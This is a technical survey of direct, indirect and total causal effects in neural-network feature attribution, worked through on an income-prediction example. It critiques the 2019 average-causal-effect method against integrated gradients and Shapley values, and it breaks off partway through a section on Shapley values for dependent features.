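# Direct and indirect causal effects in feature attribution for neural networks, and training networks to represent them

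## Direct, indirect and total effects of an input on a prediction

A feature attribution assigns each input of a model a number representing its contribution to the output. Attributions are a common way of explaining neural networks, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer may want to know whether a network relies on something it should ignore. These are questions about cause and effect, and Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) called attribution "an inherently causal question" in *Neural Network Attributions*. Yet most attribution methods vary one input and leave the others alone, even though a model's inputs often influence one another in the world.

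*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a network that predicts a person's income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status influences education and job role, education influences job role, and all three influence income. The effect of status could therefore mean three things. It could be how far the output moves when we change the status entry in the input and leave the other two entries as they are. It could be how far the output moves when education and job role also change, as they would have if the person had grown up in a different household. Or it could be the effect of status on the person's actual income, which the network is only used to estimate. These effects can differ widely and even have opposite signs.

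### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. With $S$ for status, $E$ for education, $R$ for job role and $I$ for income, the equations have the form

$$S = U_S,\quad E = g(S, U_E),\quad R = h(S, E, U_R),\quad I = k(S, E, R, U_I),$$

where the $U$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out. An arrow from each cause to its direct effect gives the causal graph, which may contain no cycles. Education and job role are mediators of status, that is, inputs through which status affects the output.

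An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other equation in place, so $X$ no longer depends on its usual causes while everything downstream of $X$ still responds. If $pa(x_j)$ denotes the values of the direct causes of $X_j$, the distribution after the intervention is

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(X_i = x_i)) = \prod_{j \neq i} p(x_j \mid pa(x_j))$$

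for all combinations in which $X_i$ has the chosen value, and zero for the rest. This differs from the distribution among people who happen to have that value. Graduates come, on average, from families of higher status, so their average income reflects family as well as schooling. A lottery that handed out degrees would remove the association with family, and $do(E = e)$ describes the lottery.

Ordinary data can stand in for the lottery under certain conditions, and the usual tool is backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path from $X$ to $Y$ is one that begins with an arrow into $X$. Suppose that a set of observed variables $W$ contains no descendant of $X$ and blocks every backdoor path, which means, roughly, that no association travels along those paths once the members of $W$ are fixed. Then, writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average,

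$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, W = w]\, P(W = w).$$

For the effect of education on income, $W$ contains only status, so one compares people of equal status and then averages over the distribution of status in the whole population. No arrow points into status, so its own effect needs no adjustment. The formula cannot be used if an unobserved common cause of two variables (a latent confounder) opens a backdoor path that no observed variable blocks.

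*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) applies the formula to three inputs that share a hidden common cause and all act on $Y$. Setting $X_1$ does not change $X_2$ or $X_3$, so the correct average weights them by their joint distribution $p(x_2, x_3)$. Weighting them by $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ would attribute some of the other two inputs' influence to $X_1$. In a different graph where $X_1$ caused $X_2$, the same average would omit the part of $X_1$'s effect that passes through $X_2$, which is why $W$ may not contain descendants of $X_1$.

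### Three definitions and a worked example

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, gave the definitions that work on neural networks has since taken over. Let $x^*$ be the baseline value of $X$, let $Z$ be its mediators, and let $Z_x$ be the values the mediators would take under $do(X = x)$. $Y_x$ is the value of the output under the same intervention, and $Y_{x,z}$ its value when both $X$ and $Z$ are set. Then

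$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],$$
$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the input changes and the mediators keep their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change when the input keeps its baseline value and the mediators take the values they would have had if the input had changed. Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring, with men as the baseline and qualifications as the mediator. The direct effect is the change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications of women and employers still treated them as men. A discrimination suit concerns only the direct effect. Reddy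 and colleagues apply this distinction to income prediction and say that, for fairness, status should have no direct effect on the prediction, though it may well have an indirect one.

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediators take whatever values they would have had anyway. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl renamed it. The controlled direct effect instead holds the mediators at a level the investigator picks. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is nonzero. There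 is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct path.

A small example shows how the three definitions behave. Leave out job role and let status and education be distances from the population average, with

$$E = 2S + U,$$

where $S$ and $U$ are independent and have mean zero. Suppose the trained network computes

$$f(s, e) = 3s + e + se.$$

The product term means that education raises the prediction more for people of higher status. Now move $S$ from 0 to 1. Education is $U$ under the old value and $2 + U$ under the new one, which leaves four combinations to average over $U$:

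| Average output | Education as under $S = 0$ | Education as under $S = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Status set to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Status set to 1 | 3 | 7 |

For instance, the bottom right entry is the average of $3 + (2 + U) + (2 + U)$. The total effect is the change from the top left entry to the bottom right entry, which is 7. The direct effect is the change down the first column, which is 3. The indirect effect is the change along the first row, which is 2.

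The direct and indirect effects add up to 5, which is 2 less than the total effect. The difference comes from the product $se$, which adds to the average only when status and education both change. If education stays at its baseline, the product averages zero, and if status stays at 0, the product is zero whatever education does. Direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total only when there is no such interaction. Pearl points out that they do so in linear models, and the same holds for any function of the form $g(s) + h(e)$, even if $g$ and $h$ are nonlinear. Few networks have that form. Even if the last layer only sums the contributions of the inputs, a sigmoid that turns the sum into a probability makes the effect of one input depend on the level of the other.

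Pearl also gives an identity that holds with or without interaction. Write $TE(x, x^*)$, $DE(x, x^*)$ and $IE(x, x^*)$ for the effects of a move from $x^*$ to $x$. Then

$$TE(x, x^*) = DE(x, x^*) - IE(x^*, x).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse move, which keeps status at its baseline of $S = 1$ and returns education to its value under $S = 0$. In the table this is the step from 7 to 3, or $-4$, so the total effect is $3 - (-4) = 7$. The total effect also equals the forward indirect effect minus the reversed direct effect. The reversed direct effect is the step from 7 to 2, or $-5$, which gives $2 - (-5) = 7$.

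An analyst who wants two parts that sum to 7 must decide which part includes the interaction. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out the two conventions, which here give either a direct part of 3 and an indirect part of 4, or a direct part of 5 and an indirect part of 2. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) also notes that the split is not unique. Reddy and colleagues use Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects in a network but describe the total as the sum of the two, which contradicts those definitions when an input interacts with its mediators. In the example above, subtracting the direct effect from the total gives an indirect effect of 4, whereas the definition gives 2.

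Estimating such effects on real people is difficult, since $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ belongs to a person with one status and the education they would have had with another. No experiment observes both states in the same person. In the simplest case, where the noise terms are independent and nothing confounds the effect of $X$ on $Z$, Pearl shows that ordinary data suffice:

$$DE = \sum_z \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x^*, z]\big) P(z \mid x^*),$$
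$$IE = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x^*, z]\,\big(P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*)\big).$$

*Causal Etiology* stresses that this result requires stronger assumptions about independence between counterfactuals. This is much less of a problem for a network's output, because we can run the function $f$ on any combination of status and education. The averages therefore require only $f$ and the distribution of the mediators under each setting of the input. That distribution still has to come from causal knowledge about the world. There is also some doubt about how a network behaves on combinations that were rare in its training data.

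### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network $F$ at an input $x$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline stands for the absence of the input; for object recognition it could be a black image. Their own method, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the network's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

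$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral. Using only the gradient at the input would take less computation, but it can miss the change in output entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but IG returns 1, the full difference from the baseline. IG attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

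The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. It takes a function $v(T)$, the value of the output when only the inputs in the set $T$ are revealed, and averages the marginal contribution of input $i$ over all orders in which the $n$ inputs can be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists the properties that uniquely determine the Shapley values: they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, an input that never changes $v$ receives zero, inputs with identical contributions receive identical values, and the values are linear in $v$. These properties don't determine how to handle the unrevealed inputs. One can fix them at a baseline or average over them in several ways, and the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values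 differ only in that choice.

IG and the Shapley value can give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 3)$, IG attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result, but argued that IG is the only method in its family that treats symmetric inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of axioms that uniquely identify IG.

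IG and the Shapley value happen to agree on the income network. For a person with $s = 1$ and $e = 2$, the network outputs 7, compared with 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. IG gives status $\int_0^1 (3 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 4$ and education $2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 3$. For the Shapley value, unrevealed inputs stay at the baseline. Status contributes 3 if it is revealed first and 5 if second, an average of 4, and education again receives 3. Each input thus gets half of the interaction. But this person has $U = 0$, so all of their education above the average came from status, which neither method takes into account.

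Total effects need not add up to the change in the prediction. The total effect of status is 7, and the total effect of moving education from 0 to 2, with status as it usually is, is 2. Their sum is 9, more than the prediction's change of 7, because it counts the part of status's influence that runs through education twice. An attribution with completeness divides a difference in the prediction among the inputs, while a total effect measures the result of one intervention, so the two cannot match number for number. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore drop completeness as a requirement. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) scores attribution methods against interventional effects by comparing only how the two rank the inputs.

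### Three targets

Studies that promise the causal effect of an input have aimed at different quantities. The narrowest is the effect on the network's output with the other inputs left alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_i, X_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_i^*, X_{-i})],$$

where $X_{-i}$, the other inputs, keep their usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues defend this target by keeping the features of the real person apart from the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. Typing a different status into the computer does not send anyone to university, and the output belongs to the computer rather than to the external world. The effects of Chattopadhyay and colleagues are of the same type, since in a plain network no input feeds into another.

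In the income example, this effect is 3 plus average education, which is zero. It equals the direct effect because average education happens to match its value under the baseline, $S = 0$. If the average status were one half, average education would be 1 and this effect would be 4, while the direct effect from the same baseline would still be 3. They would differ because the direct effect holds education at the value it would have under the baseline, while this effect averages over the distribution of education in the population.

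A broader target is the effect on the network's output when the other inputs respond as they do in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_i = x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_i = x_i^*)].$$

For status this is the total effect, 7. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) build the method in *Causal Shapley Values* on interventions of this kind because, they argue, a root cause that works mainly through other inputs, such as a genetic marker, would otherwise nearly disappear from the explanation. Michiels and colleagues use a version of the total effect as the ground truth in their synthetic test, with the remaining root causes fixed at their values for the individual case. They acknowledge that accounting for dependencies between inputs is contested.

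Both targets are useful, as a second network shows. If $U$ varies very little, education is nearly $2S$, and a network that computes $5s + e$ will give almost the same prediction as the first for every real person. The effect of status is 3 in the first network and 5 in the second if education is held fixed, but 7 in both if education responds to status. An auditor who suspects that a network uses status directly needs the effects with education held fixed. Someone who wants to know how predictions would change for people who had grown up in better circumstances needs the total effect, 7.

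The remaining target is the effect on the real outcome, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i^*)]$, in which no network appears. It coincides with the effect on the output, other inputs responding, under two conditions. The network must have learned the true average of the outcome for each combination of inputs, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, at least for the combinations that the intervention brings about. And once the other inputs are known, setting $X_i$ to a value must imply the same average outcome as observing that value:

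$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i), X_{-i}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i = x_i, X_{-i}].$$

Training on enough data may bring a network close to the first condition. The second is a fact about the world, so making the network more accurate cannot make it true. Suppose that $U$ is innate ability, which nobody records, and that income depends on ability alone, so that $I = U$. Since $E = 2S + U$, a network can predict income perfectly by computing $e - 2s$. Status has no causes in this model, so it meets the second condition, and its total effect in the network is correctly zero. But its direct effect in the network is $-2$ and its indirect effect is $+2$, while both are zero in the world. Education does not meet the condition, and the network's prediction rises by 1 for each unit of education, although education does not influence income. A correct total effect is therefore not evidence that the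 direct and indirect effects are correct.

The condition also fails for an input that is a consequence of the outcome. If a network predicts income from the price of a person's house, a higher price raises the prediction but does not change the income. The literature sometimes uses the same names for effects on the real outcome and effects on the model's output. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats "do-Shapley value" and "causal Shapley value" as synonyms. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses "do-Shapley value" for the real outcome and "causal Shapley value" for the model's output, and argues that the two behave fundamentally differently when a feature is an effect of the outcome. In its test case, with a known SCM and 1,000 samples from each intervention, the values for the model's output assigned negative relevance to a suppressor variable (one that helps prediction only by cancelling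 noise in another input). *cc-Shapley* counts this result as false.

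## 2019: average causal effects in a trained network

At the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chattopadhyay and colleagues presented a method for estimating how a trained network's output would change, on average, if someone set one input to a chosen value. To their knowledge, it was the first causal approach to attribution in neural networks. Others had already described networks as causal graphs but had not used the graphs to compute attributions.

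### The network as a causal model

A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction, and each neuron computes a function of the neurons in the previous layer. A structural equation has the same form. If $l_1$ is the input layer and $l_n$ the output layer, the whole network is the SCM

$$l_1 = f_1(U),\quad l_2 = f_2(l_1),\quad \dots,\quad l_n = f_n(l_{n-1}).$$

$U$ stands for whatever produced the inputs. The other equations contain no noise, since a trained network always gives the same output for the same input.

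Substitution removes the hidden layers. In a network with one hidden layer, where $h = f_2(x)$ and $y = f_3(h)$, replacing $h$ in the second equation gives $y = f_3(f_2(x))$, a function of the inputs alone. On the graph, this deletes the hidden neurons and draws an arrow from each input to each output. Repeating the substitution layer by layer reduces any feedforward network to an SCM that contains only inputs and outputs. The function stays the same, so the reduction loses nothing if the question is about inputs. Researchers who study a network's internal workings keep the hidden layers. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), for example, hidden activations are variables, and an intervention may set a neuron to zero or copy in an activation from another run.

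The reduced graph has no arrows between inputs, because no neuron in the first layer feeds another. Any path between two inputs must therefore run through an unobserved common cause or through an output. The intervention $do(x_i = \alpha)$ removes every arrow into $x_i$, which cuts all the paths through common causes. The paths through an output carry no association either, because two causes of the same variable need not be related to each other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the intervened input is separated from all other inputs (their Proposition 2), and hence that

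$$P(x_j \mid do(x_i = \alpha)) = P(x_j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

(their Corollary 2.1). The other inputs keep their usual distribution, including their correlations with one another.

This is correct for the network as software, since overwriting one input entry leaves the others unchanged. It's an assumption if the inputs represent things in the world. The proof attributes any dependence between inputs to a common cause, but one input influencing another also produces dependence. Status and education are correlated because status influences education, and the income network's architecture doesn't represent that influence.

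Chattopadhyay and colleagues state the assumption openly and defend it with the example of images. Neighboring pixels are correlated because the same scene produced them, but they do not cause each other. Painting over part of a picture would not change the pixels next to it. In a 2022 talk, *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models*, Balasubramanian, one of the method's developers, described this setting as "often valid".

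The defence works for pixels, but pixels may be the wrong unit for an explanation. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out that changing one background pixel usually has no effect on the prediction, while photographing the subject against a different background may change it completely. They prefer to explain predictions with features that people can interpret, such as fluid in the lung on an X-ray. Such features can cause one another, since treating one symptom may relieve another. The assumption that inputs do not cause one another is therefore most plausible for inputs that are individually of little interest, and less plausible for tables of measurements such as the income data.

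### The average causal effect and its baseline

The attribution of input $x_i$ at the value $\alpha$ is its average causal effect (ACE) on the output $y$:

$$ACE^{y}_{do(x_i = \alpha)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - baseline_{x_i}.$$

The first term is called the interventional expectation. For the baseline, Chattopadhyay and colleagues average this same quantity over all the values that an intervention might choose:

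$$baseline_{x_i} = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]\big].$$

They let $\alpha$ vary uniformly between the input's lowest and highest values when they had no other information. They considered a point on the network's decision boundary the ideal baseline, because the prediction is neutral there. Fixed reference points, such as a vector of zeros, are known to give attributions that can change when someone merely shifts the scale of the inputs. An analyst with a meaningful reference value can still use it, and the ACE is then the difference between two interventions, as in the previous section.

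The scores depend on the averaged baseline, which changes with the input's range. For the income network $f(s, e) = 3s + e + se$ with average education zero, the interventional expectation of $S = \alpha$ is $3\alpha$. If status ranges from $-1$ to $1$, the baseline is 0 and a status of 1 has an ACE of 3. If a long upper tail extends the range to $3$, the baseline is 3 and the same status has an ACE of 0, although the network hasn't changed. An ACE of zero at one value means only that the expected output there equals the baseline. An input has no average effect only if its ACE is zero over the whole range.

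### Estimating the interventional expectation

The simplest way to compute $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ is to set $x_i$ to $\alpha$ in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. Plotting this average against $\alpha$ gives a partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that its formula is identical to backdoor adjustment with all the other inputs in the adjustment set. This adjustment is valid only if none of the other inputs is a descendant of $x_i$. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show that when some of them are descendants, the plot gives a direct effect, with the mediators held at their values in the data.

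Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this simple average because they expect it to have a high variance when there are many inputs, and because it requires a pass through the training data for every value of $\alpha$. The second reason is stronger, because the error of an average over $n$ examples depends on $n$ and on how much the output varies, not directly on the number of inputs.

Their alternative needs only the means and covariances of the inputs. Write $f$ for the reduced network, $x$ for the vector of inputs and $\mu$ for its average under the intervention, so that $\mu_j = \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$. By Corollary 2.1, $\mu_j$ is the ordinary average of $x_j$ in the training data for every other input, and $\mu_i = \alpha$. A second-order Taylor expansion around $\mu$ gives

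$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^T (x - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu)^T \nabla^2 f(\mu)\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $\nabla^2 f$ the matrix of second derivatives. Now average both sides under the intervention. The middle term disappears because $x - \mu$ averages zero. In the last term, each second derivative multiplies the product of two deviations from the mean, and the average of such a product is a covariance. This leaves

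$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{l \neq i} \frac{\partial^2 f(\mu)}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_l}\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l).$$

The sums leave out $x_i$ because an input fixed at $\alpha$ doesn't vary. The remaining covariances are those of the training data, again by Corollary 2.1, so they only need to be computed once for all interventions.

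The function $f(a, b, c) = abc$ shows what the second term does. Let $\bar b$ and $\bar c$ be the averages of $b$ and $c$, and set $a$ to $\alpha$. Then $f(\mu) = \alpha \bar b \bar c$. The second derivative with respect to $b$ and $c$ is $\alpha$, and it enters the sum twice, so half the sum is $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, c)$. The total, $\alpha(\bar b \bar c + \mathrm{Cov}(b, c))$, is exactly $\alpha$ times the average of $bc$. The method accounts for correlation among the inputs it does not set, regardless of what caused that correlation.

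The estimate is exact if $f$ is at most quadratic in the other inputs, and otherwise it ignores the higher-order terms. The derivation also assumes smooth activation functions. Networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are piecewise linear. Within each piece, their second derivatives are zero, apart from any curvature added by the output function, so the correction can miss interactions at the boundaries between pieces. For images, Chattopadhyay and colleagues add a shortcut that avoids computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

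This procedure gives the interventional expectation at one value of $\alpha$. To get a whole curve, the method repeats the estimate at evenly spaced values and fits a polynomial in $x_i$, called a causal regressor, to the results. Bayesian model selection chooses the polynomial's order, and Bayesian linear regression fits its coefficients. Integrating the polynomial over the input's range gives the baseline, and evaluating it at any new value gives the interventional expectation without another calculation on the network. The regression also returns a variance at each point, and a high variance indicates that more interventions are needed there. The regression only smooths estimates that already rest on the assumption about the inputs, so it involves no causal inference despite its name.

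### A product of two inputs

To show what is wrong with earlier methods, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function $f(a, b) = ab$ with a baseline of $(2, 2)$. They compare the inputs $(3, 5)$ and $(3, 100)$, which have the same value of $a$. For the first of them, integrated gradients gives

$$IG_a = (3 - 2)\int_0^1 (2 + 3t)\,dt = 3.5, \qquad IG_b = (5 - 2)\int_0^1 (2 + t)\,dt = 7.5.$$

For $(3, 100)$ the same calculation gives 51 for $a$ and 245 for $b$, so the score of $a$ rises from 3.5 to 51 although only $b$ changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, since the whole difference between the two outputs is due to $b$. The published figures, such as 3.4985 and 50.951, differ slightly because they are numerical approximations.

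The ACE of $a = 3$ doesn't have this property. The interventional expectation is $3\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the average of $b$. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 4, the baseline is $2\bar b$, so the ACE is $\bar b$ regardless of the value of $b$ in the individual case.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 100 to the output when $b$ is 100, but only 5 when $b$ is 5. A patient who asks why a model rated their risk as high may need to know that a second condition made the first one much more dangerous. IG takes such a combination into account, while the ACE averages over it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this distinction when they call gradients and perturbations special cases of an individual causal effect, which holds the other inputs at their values in one particular case. The example therefore shows how individual and average effects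 differ, not that IG is wrong about the function.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Drawing a separate copy of the network for each time step removes the loops from the graph, and the same reduction then applies. Corollary 2.1 still holds if the network does not feed its outputs back in as inputs.

Many networks that predict sequences feed each output back as the next input. In these networks, setting the input at one time changes the next output, which changes the next input, and so on. To simulate this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take each training sequence up to the chosen time, set the input at that time to $\alpha$ and let the network generate the steps that follow. They then use the means and covariances of these generated sequences in the Taylor formula, instead of those of the training data.

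Later inputs act as mediators here, so the result is a total effect. Calculating it requires no outside knowledge, because the network computes each new input from the earlier ones. The income network has no comparable equation for education. Reddy and colleagues later generalized from this difference, stating that an indirect effect exists in a network only if the network connects an input to the inputs it influences.

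Long sequences would require many simulations, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues also limit how far back the method goes. They find the largest time lag at which the derivative of the output with respect to the earlier input has a nonzero determinant, and average this lag over the data. They then compute attributions only for inputs within the average lag.

### The experiments

The experiments cover four kinds of data, and none of them compares the estimated effects with known numerical values.

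On the Iris dataset, a three-layer network with rectified linear units learned to classify irises into three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. The causal regressors were positive for *setosa* at small petal lengths and widths, for *versicolor* at moderate ones and for *virginica* at large ones. A decision tree trained on the same data separated the species at matching petal widths. The regressors showed the opposite trend for sepal width, which agreed with a scatter plot. These checks show that the network learned the patterns in the data, but they do not provide a ground truth for its causal effects. The method also averages over implausible flowers with very wide but very short petals, because setting the petal width leaves the length at its usual distribution, even though the two increase together across the three species. Partial dependence plots had offered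 a global view of a network for years, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no other attribution method offers such a view.

The sequence task comes closer to having a ground truth because its rule is known. Each sequence had 10 to 15 values. The first three came from a normal distribution centered on $1$ for one class and on $-1$ for the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron reached 98.94% accuracy. On a test sequence, the ACE gave the first two inputs scores of about 0.5 and 0.7 and the third zero, whereas IG gave the three inputs scores of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

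By the rule that generated the data, IG looks right and the ACE looks wrong. But the target is what the network learned, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the network directly. They replaced one input at a time with noise around zero in a million test sequences and counted how many predictions changed:

| Input replaced | Predictions changed (of 1,000,000) | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
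| None | – | 0.01059 |
| First | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.01059 |

They concluded that the network never uses the third input and that correlations between the inputs had distorted IG's result. The test does support the ACE of zero for ordinary sequences. However, IG uses only the network's gradients between the baseline and the input, not information about correlations in the data. If IG gives the third input a positive score, the network's output must depend on that input somewhere between the baseline and the input, even if it doesn't on complete sequences. When the first two values are clear, the third may not affect the output. Replacing one input at a time cannot show what the network would do if the first two were missing as well.

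The counts for the other two inputs don't favor the ACE either. Replacing the first input changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second, but the ACE ranked the second higher. IG ranked the first higher. The comparison is rough, because the scores measure changes in the output and the counts include only changes large enough to reverse a prediction.

A recurrent network learned to predict an airplane's trajectory from flight data published by NASA, with its own outputs as the next inputs. The relevant window was about 20 seconds. In one flight the runway was slippery, the pilot could not brake in time, and the airplane accelerated sharply after touchdown. Chattopadhyay and colleagues computed attributions for its lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Lateral acceleration, longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll from up to seven seconds earlier had strong effects.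 The attributions for a normal flight showed no such structure, and those from IG did not differ starkly between the two flights. They found that the result agreed strongly with the flight data recorder's report, but that report describes what happened to the airplane, so it can't confirm which inputs the network relied on. Two flights are also very few for a comparison of methods.

The last experiment used a network that generates images of handwritten digits. Its inputs were ten variables for the digit's class and ten continuous variables for its style, and its outputs were the image's pixels. The style variables are independent of one another by design, so they satisfy the assumption about inputs. The class variables constrain each other, since choosing one digit rules out the rest, and the calculation accounted for this. As expected, choosing a class had a positive effect on the pixels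 where that digit appears. One style variable controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the other eight had no visible effect.

The class variables had a known meaning, so this experiment has the clearest ground truth of the four. The meaning of the style variables was not known in advance, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked it by changing each variable and looking at the images. Computing the ACE involves making the same changes and then averaging the results, so the two were almost certain to agree. The experiment also does not test the Taylor estimate, because the researchers knew the distribution of the inputs and could sample the averages directly.

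### Effects through other inputs

Among these experiments, only the flight data involved an input that influences another input. Under Corollary 2.1, average education in the income example stays at zero after $do(S = 1)$, so the method reports an effect of 3 relative to a status of 0, while the total effect is 7. Reddy and colleagues prove that the indirect effect of any input is zero in an ordinary feedforward network viewed this way. If no other input responds, the mediators have the same values under $do(X = x)$ as under $do(X = x^*)$, so the two terms in the definition of the indirect effect cancel. The method would return this zero for any data and any weights, so the zero is not evidence that status affects income only directly.

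The sign can be wrong too. Loftus and colleagues describe a model in which parental income $P$ raises school funding $F$, and both affect a graduate's salary:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{salary} = F - P^2 + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose a network has learned the true average salary, $F - P^2$, where $F$ is funding and $P$ is parental income. When parental income rises from 0 to 1, the 2019 method keeps funding at its usual distribution and returns an effect of $-1$. If funding is allowed to respond, it rises by 2 on average, so the total effect is $+1$. Someone who took $-1$ as the total effect would wrongly conclude that this rise in parental income lowers the predicted salary.

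The problem affects only inputs that influence other inputs. In the two-variable example, education does not influence the other input, so its ACE relative to a fixed baseline is also its total effect. An analyst can therefore check the assumption for one input at a time. Zhao and Hastie do this for house prices in Boston, arguing that air pollution is unlikely to cause the other variables in the data, such as distance to highways or the share of industrial land.

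The choice also matters for explanations that list causes instead of scoring them. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives the example of an applicant with high expenses, an unsecured exposure and no high income. If the features are causally independent, no single one is a cause of the prediction, but each of the three possible pairs is a minimal cause. When the graph lets income influence expenses, cash flow and exposure, the lack of a high income is a sufficient cause by itself.

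Many later researchers nevertheless adopted the 2019 definition. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) describes it as unbiased and uses it to help classifiers generalize to new kinds of data. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) also removes the hidden layers from the graph but restores the arrows between inputs, so it can define a total effect that differs from the direct one. Reddy and colleagues later built those arrows into the network itself.

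## 2020: the dispute over dependent features

The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues sets one input without changing the others. In 2020 researchers disagreed, mostly in work on Shapley values, about whether an attribution method should do this. Computing a Shapley value requires a rule for assigning values to the inputs not yet revealed, and the choice of rule matters when the inputs depend on one another.

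In a simpler version of the income example, status and education still follow $E = 2S + U$, with all means zero, but the network returns only education, $f(s, e) = e$. A person with $s = 1$ and $e = 2$ gets a prediction of 2, which is 2 above the average. The disagreement is over whether status should receive any credit for this difference, given that the network never uses it.

### Four Shapley values for one prediction

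Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Under every rule, $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(\{S, E\}) = 2$. Revealing education alone also gives 2, because the prediction depends only on education. The rules differ only in $v(\{S\})$, the expected prediction for someone whose status is 1 and whose education is hidden.

The marginal Shapley value draws hidden inputs from their usual distribution, regardless of the revealed inputs. Average education is zero, so $v(\{S\}) = 0$. Status therefore contributes nothing, whichever input is revealed first, and education receives 2.

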